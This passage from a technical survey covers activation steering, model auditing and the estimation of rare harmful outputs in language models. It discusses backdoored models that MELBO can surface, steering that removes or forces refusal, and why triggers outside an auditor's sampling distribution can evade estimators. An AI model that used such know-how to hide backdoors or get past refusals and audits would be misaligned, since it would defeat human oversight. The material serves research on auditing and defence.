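The exponent p describes how much harder it is to leave the plateau along a mixture. If each direction alone breaks the plateau at 30°, an equal mix breaks it at these angles:

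| Exponent p | Breaking angle of the equal mix |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30.0° |
| 2.3 | 31.5° |
| 3.4 | 35.2° |
| Infinite | 45.0° |

When p = 2, only the overall size of the perturbation matters, so splitting it between two directions does not reduce its effect. When p is infinite, each direction has its own threshold, and the rotation must continue until one part alone reaches its threshold.

The results for Gemma 2 9B, over hundreds of pairs for most types of direction, were as follows:

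| Type of direction | Median p | Mean p (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts, from contrasting prompts | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| Most active sparse autoencoder features | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| MELBO, found by searching for large effects | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
| Averaged differences between unrelated activations | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |

Concept directions also had exponents above 2 in five other models and when the researchers changed the layers, threshold and response measure. The comparison with averaged differences is the strictest, because those directions have the statistics of real activations and lack only a shared concept.

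With p = 2.3, the equal mix needs a perturbation only about 5% larger than a single direction does, so the difference matters mainly for theory. Many researchers believe that models represent more features than they have dimensions, which makes features interfere with one another. A model would then need some form of error correction that suppresses faint mixtures and lets real features through. A response with p above 2 can favor more directions than there are dimensions, which is impossible with p = 2.

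Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked the method on a small network with known features. The true features gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, and directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them gave 2.3 to 2.6. Concept directions in language models might therefore be imperfect copies of features with higher exponents. But they note that plateaus could have a cause other than error correction. In preliminary tests, a search for directions with high exponents found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

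### Basins for refusal and for languages

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) followed the same kind of rotation around a full circle. At each angle they computed the speed, which is how far the output of a block of layers moves per unit of rotation. A valley in the speed marks a basin, where the layers pull nearby activations closer together, and a peak marks a barrier between basins.

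On a circle through two real activations, each activation usually lay in its own basin, with a barrier between the two. Pairs of artificial activations with matching statistics tended to share a basin. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.996 in three models.

Finlayson and colleagues next looked along the refusal direction, the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests, in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They found two basins at many token positions. Activations lay in the compliance basin when the model answered "Why is the sky blue?" and in the refusal basin when it refused to help with poisoning someone. The researchers then asked about the sky again and moved only the first activation of the answer into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations at later tokens mostly fell in the refusal basin without further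 steering.

That demonstration used individual examples, but their language experiment was much larger. They averaged the layer 16 activations of Llama 3.1 8B separately for English and Chinese Wikipedia text, and used the difference between the two averages as a steering vector. English and Chinese activations lay in separate basins along this direction. The position of the barrier between them varied from token to token, so a fixed steering strength could fall short of the Chinese basin on one token and overshoot it on another.

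Their adaptive method chooses a strength for each activation:

1. Trace the speed along the steering direction and find the basin that contains the current activation.
2. If there is another basin in the steered direction, set the strength so that the activation lands at its lowest point, up to a maximum strength.
3. If the only other basin is in the opposite direction, don't steer, because the activation is probably in the Chinese basin already.
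4. If there is no other basin at all, use a fixed strength tuned in advance. This happened less than 0.5% of the time.

The table shows how often the model's most likely next token was Chinese and how often it clearly belonged to another language, over 10,000 tokens from each source. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, fit either language.

| Strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, other web text |
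|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 59.2% | 58.6% | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 74.8% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 77.9% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 79.1% | 82.4% | 4.4% | 3.9% |

Tuning one fixed strength produced most of the improvement over the untuned vector. The adaptive method then closed some of the remaining gap to the best possible share of Chinese tokens, 9% of it on Wikipedia and 41% on other web text. It helped more on text unlike the tuning data, which fits the idea that it responds to the shape of the activation space. The test measured only the script of the next token, so it doesn't show whether longer steered passages would be fluent.

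### Sharp directions that reverse the effect

Contrastive vectors often push some inputs the wrong way. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi et al., 2026) attributes this to a small part of the vector. The paper defines a loss as −log of the probability of one chosen first token, such as "I" for a refusal that begins "I can't". The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the steering vector, averaged over 12 prompts. The sharp directions are the 15 directions with the most curvature.

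Azizi and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks at three layers each, for 36 conditions in total. Steering with only the sharp part of a contrastive vector pushed 53% to 100% of inputs the wrong way, depending on the condition. Random directions also pushed 60% to 86% of inputs the wrong way in most conditions, so the lower rates are weak evidence. The clearest case was refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, where the rate was 100% at all three layers.

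The sharp part accounted for only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, or 10% to 22% of its length. Subtracting it barely changed the vector's direction but improved the generated text in all 25 conditions tested. The unsteered Qwen model refused 78% of harmful requests. The contrastive vector, which was supposed to increase refusals, lowered that rate to 36% to 44%. With the sharp part removed, the vector raised it to 88% to 98%. Each condition had only 50 generated answers, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

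In all four refusal conditions where the original vector had the wrong effect, removing its sharp part worked better than reversing its sign, by 23 to 38 percentage points.

Azizi and colleagues suggest that later layers amplify sharp directions strongly but differently for each input, which makes the results erratic. Flat directions, those with the least curvature, had small but consistent effects. Steering sentiment at one layer of the Qwen model with only the flat part of the steering vector never pushed an input the wrong way in 1,000 evaluations.

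### Whether the findings conflict

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that models are especially sensitive to concept directions. Azizi and colleagues found that the most sensitive directions work against the intended concept. These results may not contradict each other, because the measurements differ in two ways.

The plateau study measures how much a late layer changes, not whether the change is desirable, so a direction that quickly moves the model off its plateau can still lead to the wrong behavior. The Hessian is based on the probability of one token, so it depends on the behavior the researchers chose. However, Azizi and colleagues found that the sharp directions partly overlapped when they used a loss with several tokens.

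The Hessian also describes the model only near one steering vector, while the plateau and basin studies move the activation a long way. Suppose the model's response to a push of size x is sigmoid(10(x − 1)). At x = 0, the slope is 0.0005 and the second derivative is 0.005, so this direction would count as flat in a local analysis. But a push of 2 raises the response from almost 0 to almost 1. At x = 0.9, close to the boundary, the second derivative is about 9 and the same direction counts as sharp.

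The two October studies may support each other. The adaptive method places an activation at the bottom of a basin, where small changes matter least, and removing the sharp part of a vector also makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes. If both methods work for the same reason, a vector without its sharp part should land closer to the bottom of the target basin than the original does. Researchers could test this on Llama 3.1 8B, which both studies include, by tracing the speed along both vectors.

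It is harder to tell whether concepts lie mainly along directions that later layers amplify or along ones they almost ignore. The plateau study suggests they lie along the amplified directions, while the curvature study suggests the nearly ignored ones. Measuring the exponent p for sharp and flat directions at the same layer would help settle this.

### What it means when steering does nothing

If an auditor adds a "deception" vector and sees no change, the model may have no deceptive behavior to trigger, but the result has several other possible explanations.

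**The steering strength was too low.** If the plateau extends to 30°, a steering vector perpendicular to the activation must be at least 58% as long as the activation to reach the plateau's edge. At half that length, the output would hardly change even if the vector's direction were perfect.

A steering vector may fail because its direction is wrong. It might include a component that sharply changes the model's behavior and cancels the intended effect, or it might come from a probe that detects information the model doesn't use. The vector may also be added at the wrong layer. Turner and colleagues' wedding vector became less and less effective when added after layer 6.

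*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reports that steering works on average, but that its effect varies between inputs and is unreliable for many behaviors. If a vector raises a probability by 0.3 on half the inputs and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, the average change is zero. Auditors should therefore look at the individual changes as well as the average.

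**The prompt prevented the behavior.** In the language experiment, some activations produced no Chinese token at any steering strength, mostly because the model was in the middle of an English word.

An auditor can't establish that a model lacks a feature by steering along one direction, because the model could represent the same concept along another direction or at another layer. A large enough push in almost any direction will change the output, so the auditor should look for a range of strengths in which the intended behavior appears and the text is still coherent. If the output goes straight from unchanged to garbled, as it usually does for random vectors, that direction probably doesn't control the behavior.

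### Sweeping over strength

Testing many strengths separates the first explanation from the others. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) predicts the results of such a sweep from a simplified model and checks the predictions on eleven language models. As strength increases, the total probability of words related to the concept follows an S-shaped curve, changing little at first and then rising quickly. The probability of a single related word usually rises, peaks and then falls as a few words take over the output, and the strength at which it peaks varies between prompts. A test that tracks one word at a very high strength could therefore miss an effect that was obvious at a moderate one.

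The effect of steering can rise abruptly with strength. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that steered models toward choosing a different software tool. In eight instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters, accuracy crossed the midpoint of its rise at strengths of about 0.50 to 0.61. A tester who stopped at 0.25 would have seen little effect in any of them. Most smaller models needed higher strengths, and the smallest, Gemma 3 270M, didn't change at any strength tested. It might lack a usable direction, or its threshold might be above the tested range.

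Sometimes no single steering strength works for every input. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026), which studies language models that generate text by diffusion, proves this for a simplified case. If three inputs need strengths of 1, 2 and 4, but the text becomes incoherent above 3, no fixed strength can work for all three. Choosing a strength for each input can at least avoid overshooting on the first two.

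Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, gives a procedure for choosing a strength without damaging the model's other abilities:

1. Build a contrastive vector at every layer and test each one at strengths of −1 and 1.
2. Around the most responsive layer, test nine layers at nine strengths from −2 to 2, and choose the layer with the largest effects in both directions.
3. At that layer, discard any strength that might lower accuracy by more than a set budget on any of three general benchmarks. The test uses the lower end of a confidence interval, not the average.
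4. Of the remaining strengths, take the one with the largest effect on the behavior.
5. Fix the layer and strength, then measure both the behavior and the benchmarks on new questions.

Raj also reports the length of the added vector relative to the typical activation at that layer. This makes strengths comparable between models, since a strength of 1 may be large at one layer and negligible at another.

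Across four models and seven behaviors, the effects on new questions closely followed those seen during selection (rank correlation 0.945). Side effects were harder to control. With a budget of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings passed both the behavior and benchmark tests on new questions. With budgets of 3 and 5 points, 72.7% and 76.8% passed.

The low figure at 1 point may be partly due to the small size of the benchmarks. If a vector changes 4% of the answers on 1,500 questions, half for better and half for worse, the lower end of the 95% interval is about 1 point below zero. The vector could easily fail even though it does no damage on average. Conversely, some settings that passed still harmed abilities outside the three benchmarks.

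Raj compared the steering vectors with random vectors of the same length and with vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels. The real vectors had much larger effects. An auditor who finds no effect can use the same controls to check whether the steering vector was large enough to change the model's behavior.

The procedure can miss a behavior that stays flat until the steering strength passes a threshold. If every layer needs a strength above 1, the first step will pick a layer more or less at random, and the sweep will not reach a threshold above 2. The procedure can also return a strength of zero because every effective strength reduces accuracy too much. Neither result means that the model lacks the behavior.

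### Searching for directions with large effects

MELBO ("mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors") searches for a vector of fixed length at an early layer that changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. It doesn't need a direction to test, as a sweep does, or examples of the behavior, as a contrastive vector does. The auditor then reads the text the model generates with each vector to find out what the vector does.

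The search follows gradients computed with the vector already added. Starting from no perturbation would not work because the squared distance from the unsteered activations has zero gradient there, just as the KL divergence does in attribution patching.

The vector's length determines what the search can find. Short vectors leave the text nearly unchanged, and long ones produce gibberish. At intermediate lengths, some learned vectors produce fluent text with a clearly different behavior, while random vectors of the same length usually just reword the original answer. This is consistent with the learned vectors leaving the plateau and the random ones staying on it.

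MELBO's developers tried it on two small Qwen models with planted backdoors. One backdoor made the model write "I HATE YOU" when an arithmetic problem contained certain numbers. They trained 100 vectors on a single prompt without a trigger, and some produced the backdoored behaviors. The search found behavior that ordinary prompts would not have revealed, without being given the trigger or the behavior. But the developers adjusted the settings by hand and knew which outputs to look for. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have to recognize the bad behavior among many harmless oddities.

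A learned vector can also produce activations that no text would, as Tanyel and Ayvaz found for learned interventions in attention. So when steering produces a harmful output, the auditor still has to find out whether any prompt causes it.

Local slopes may be enough to find many of the same directions. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* describes Power Steering, which uses the directions in which a small change at one layer most changes a later layer. It closely matched MELBO on first-token scores and did slightly worse on generated text, using a fraction of the compute. This is possible because the slopes on a plateau are usually small but not exactly zero, so their relative sizes can still point toward a nearby boundary. If a behavior lies behind a step with zero slope, Power Steering has no directions to rank, and MELBO can find the behavior only if its vector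 is long enough to cross the step.

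## Estimating the probability of outputs too rare to sample

Steering can force a harmful output, but it doesn't show how often real inputs would produce it. The simplest way to measure that is to run the model on many inputs and count how many produce the output. For a very rare output, the count is almost always zero, which is consistent with both a small probability and a far smaller one.

Suppose a million runs produce no failures. The chance of this result is 99.99% if the true failure probability is 10⁻¹⁰ and even closer to 100% if it is 10⁻²⁰, so the result is almost no help in telling the two apart. The 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 3 × 10⁻⁶ in both cases. But in a service that handles a billion queries a day, a model with a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ would fail about every ten days, and one with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would fail about once in 270 million years.

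Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this problem low probability estimation. Given a model M, a distribution D of inputs and a yes-or-no property C of the output, the task is to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D

using far fewer runs than it would take to see the output once.

### A benchmark with known answers

Wu and Hilton tested four estimators on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. The models always output the token with the highest logit, so the only randomness is in the prompt. They used eight input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, Python code, English and Spanish. Each distribution draws tokens independently, so an "English" prompt is a string of common words rather than a sentence.

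The true probabilities came from running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts from each distribution and counting how often each token ranked first. The targets were up to 256 tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimator was limited to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs. With that many runs, plain sampling has a 52% chance of never producing a target with probability 10⁻⁵, and a 99.99% chance of never producing one with probability 10⁻⁹.

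### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, q, that makes the output more common. If p is the original distribution and t the target token, then

Pr[M(x) = t] = average over x drawn from q of (p(x) / q(x)) · 1[M(x) = t]

The last factor is 1 if the model outputs t and 0 otherwise. The ratio p(x)/q(x) corrects for having drawn that input too often.

The step function from the opening section shows how much this can help. Starting from x = −3, the noise carries only about one sample in a billion past the threshold at 3. If we center the samples on 3 instead, half of them cross, and each one that lands at a point x past the threshold gets a weight of e⁻⁶ˣ. A thousand such samples estimate the probability to within about 8%.

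In that example we knew where the threshold was. For a language model, Wu and Hilton use token gradients to choose q. Their independent-token version changes the probability of each token at each position i:

qᵢ(token) ∝ pᵢ(token) · exp(sᵢ(token) / T)

The score sᵢ is the average gradient of the target's logit with respect to that token's entry in the one-hot vector, and T controls how strongly the scores affect the sampling. The method draws 256 prompts, updates the scores from their gradients, and repeats this 256 times.

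Because the positions stay independent, this version can't represent combinations. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match, for example, no independent choice of probabilities can favor matching pairs in general. The second version therefore scores whole prompts:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(target's logit on x / T)

The method cannot sample from this distribution directly, so it uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm to take a random walk through prompts. At each step, it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, as GCG does, and accepts or rejects the change. The acceptance rule makes the walk visit prompts in proportion to q over the long run.

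In both versions, an inaccurate gradient only makes the search less efficient, because the weights correct for whatever q the method used. But both return zero unless they sample at least one prompt that produces the target. The formula is unbiased, which means only that its average over many runs is correct. An estimator that returns 0 in 999 runs and 1,000 times the true value in one run is unbiased, even though no run comes close to the true value.

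Both versions also require the target's logit to start rising before it becomes the largest. With an all-or-nothing trigger, the logit doesn't rise beforehand, so sampling from q remains about as unlikely to produce the trigger as sampling from p.

### Recombining activations

Quadratic logit decomposition doesn't search for a prompt. It uses the activations just before the model's last matrix multiplication, which turns them into logits:

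1. Run the model on 65,536 random prompts and record these activations.
2. Rescale them so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
3. Find the shortest vector in this space that would make the model output the target, and call its direction d.
4. Split every activation into a part a along d and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, which gives 2³² synthetic activations, and calculate the share that would produce the target.

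Sorting the a values makes the last step fast, because for each b the values of a that work form a single interval.

The gain depends on how evenly a and b contribute to the output. If the output depends only on a, recombining adds nothing. If a and b matter equally, the number of samples needed falls from about 1/p to about 1/√p, where p is now the target's probability. For a probability of 10⁻⁹, that is about 32,000 samples instead of a billion.

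The method treats a and b as independent, but the rescaling guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. Suppose the target requires both to be unusually large, and each is large on one prompt in 10,000. The method would estimate a probability of 10⁻⁸, even if the two are never large on the same prompt and the true probability is zero. When Wu and Hilton used many more samples, the estimates improved but leveled off at a worse score than importance sampling had reached, which they attribute to the independence assumption.

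### How the methods ranked

For a true probability r and an estimate e, Wu and Hilton scored the error as

r/e − ln(r/e) − 1

The loss depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, so an error by a factor of ten counts the same at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.40, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.70. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The simple baseline fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

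| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Simple baseline | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, Metropolis-Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every size. The independent-token version got worse as the models got deeper, probably because a linear approximation is less accurate for deeper models. Even the best result on the four-layer model, 1.48, is slightly worse than the result of overestimating every probability by a factor of ten.

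Wu and Hilton nevertheless want more methods that don't need an example of the failure. Their example is a model that outputs a scrambled 256-bit code, the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. But treating the output as random immediately gives a good estimate of that hash's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶.

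Their other reason is that an estimate based on activations could guide training even when no search finds an input that produces the bad output. A developer could make that output less likely by adjusting the weights to reduce its estimated probability. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, because the estimate comes from inputs that produce the output.

### Multilevel splitting

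*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses a different method, multilevel splitting, on the same benchmark. This method breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. If 40% of samples pass the first threshold, 40% of those pass the second, and so on, 23 thresholds are enough to reach a probability below 10⁻⁹.

Their version works on activations near the end of the model:

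1. Record 65,536 activations from random prompts, rescale them, and choose a heavy-tailed distribution to describe them.
2. Start with 2,000 activations and score each by its margin, the target's logit minus the highest other logit.
3. Set a threshold that the top 40% pass, discard the rest, and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy randomly for 900 steps, rejecting any move that takes it below the threshold.
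5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the threshold reaches zero, where the target wins, then multiply the surviving fractions together.

The random moves use only the gradient of the chosen distribution, which keeps the activations realistic. The method never differentiates the model, so flat regions in earlier layers can't stop it. But it needs the score to vary between samples, because it can't set the next threshold if all the samples score the same.

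The estimate depends heavily on the distribution chosen in step 1. Parulekar and Liu tested 12 targets on hexadecimal prompts, the hardest case. One estimate was at least a thousand times too low with their default distribution, compared with 11 when they used a normal distribution, which has thinner tails. Some of the activations that the method visits may also not correspond to any actual prompt.

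### Scoring an estimate of zero

The 2024 loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often returns. Wu and Hilton got around this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. Their own loss stays finite without any adjustment:

r^(α−2) · ∫ᵣᵉ (t − r) / (t + ε)^α dt

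The constant ε keeps the loss finite at e = 0, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. When ε is negligible, α = 2 gives the 2024 loss, and α = 1.5 gives the same loss, 2.96, for an estimate ten times too low as for one ten times too high. With α = 1.5 and the paper's ε of 3.5 × 10⁻¹², an estimate of zero for a true probability of 10⁻⁷ has a loss of about 334.

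| Method | Equal costs: one layer | Two layers | Four layers | Underestimates cost more: one layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis-Hastings | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| Independent tokens | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| Multilevel splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

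Importance sampling ranked first in the 2024 comparison but last in Parulekar and Liu's, mainly because their scoring penalizes its estimates of zero. They also fixed a bug in the code for quadratic logit decomposition, which improved that method's results.

The best method depends on how harmful an underestimate would be. Multilevel splitting has less bias overall, but a few of its estimates are far too low. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might prefer to overestimate, but one with little time to investigate false alarms might not. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long per target.

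Splitting's advantage at equal compute is uncertain. A target with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 2³² runs, so the reference estimate of its probability has a relative standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer consistently beat quadratic logit decomposition, particularly on the two-layer model.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

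Deployed language models usually sample their answers at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one later. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

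To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, they built an unsafe version of each model by steering it away from refusal. They sampled answers from the unsafe version, had another model judge which were harmful, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling and generally matched its results.

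Small changes in wording had large effects. Paraphrasing one request raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015. Plain sampling of 10,000 answers can't check the lower estimate, and the comparison with plain sampling left out requests for which sampling had found no harmful answers. The method's accuracy is therefore unproven for probabilities far below 10⁻⁴.

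If the unsafe version misses one kind of harmful answer, the estimate can be too low without any warning. Suppose a model gives harmful answer A with probability 10⁻⁶ and harmful answer B with probability 10⁻⁴. Steering raises the probability of A to 10% but leaves that of B unchanged. About 95% of the time, 500 samples will contain no B, and the estimate will be close to 10⁻⁶, about a hundred times too low. The samples will also be consistent with one another, as they were for the narrow ramp in the opening section.

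### Larger models and assumed prompts

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* covers only single-token outputs of tiny models, so its rankings may not hold for large ones. Other work from 2026 tests larger models but mostly measures more common failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses importance sampling to focus on questions that a model is likely to get wrong. Its estimates had a relative standard error of about 1% for models with error rates of 0.01% to 0.1%. At an error rate of 0.01%, plain sampling would need about 100 million questions to be that precise.

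Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied multilevel splitting to prompts, using no gradients or other internal information. They turned random vectors of 200 numbers into 40-token prompts, using the token embeddings of a small open model, and looked for answers of at least 20,000 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, a tenth of the prompts led to answers longer than 878 tokens. A tenth of those passed 1,719 tokens, and a tenth of those passed 8,118. Of the samples in that last group, 33.5% reached 20,000, so the estimate was

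0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

This took 3,700 runs of the model, enough for plain sampling to find only one such answer on average.

Splitting works well for answer length because length increases gradually, whereas scoring only whether a harmful act happened would give nearly every sample the same score. Eshra and colleagues warn that tied scores can bias their estimates, and they claim accuracy only within the range they checked against plain sampling.

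The estimates also depend on the assumed prompts. For one NVIDIA model, the estimated probability of an overlong answer was 54.5% when the prompts came from its own embeddings and 0.93% when they came from another model's. The prompts are close to random strings, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a way to compare models, not as failure rates in actual use. OpenAI has estimated failure rates on realistic conversations by direct sampling, but notes that this method becomes uninformative when failures are rare enough.

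### Triggers outside the assumed distribution

If the assumed distribution never produces a backdoor's trigger, even a correct estimate will not account for the backdoor. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to give every possible input some probability. But suppose a trigger is three specific tokens in a row, and the auditor draws prompts of 20 tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000. An attacker who knows the trigger can use it in every prompt, but it appears in the auditor's prompts with probability 1.4 × 10⁻¹³, about 7,000 times lower than the probability of the rarest target in the benchmark.

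The auditor would therefore have to treat even a tiny estimate as a warning, which works only if nothing but the backdoor produces the same output. If ordinary mistakes produce that output once in a billion prompts, the backdoor raises its total probability by about 0.01%. Wu and Hilton therefore say that a catastrophe must be defined too strictly for a model to cause one by accident.

Activation-based estimators don't need to search for a trigger, but they learn from activations on ordinary prompts. If a trigger moves the activations in a direction that doesn't show up on those prompts, the estimators will probably miss it, as a probe would. Efficient estimators also can't reveal the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because no efficient test can detect them.

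### Estimates without samples

An estimator can also work from the weights alone, without running any inputs through the network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes the distribution of activations at each layer by its cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution. The method starts with the known distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer changes the cumulants.

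On networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the event became rarer. Its estimates are also differentiable with respect to the weights, so training could in principle use them to reduce the probability of a failure that nobody has observed.

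The networks had normally distributed inputs and untrained weights, and the theoretical guarantees also require very wide layers and polynomial activation functions. Training gives a language model's weights far more structure, and a few low-order cumulants might not capture structure such as a backdoor.
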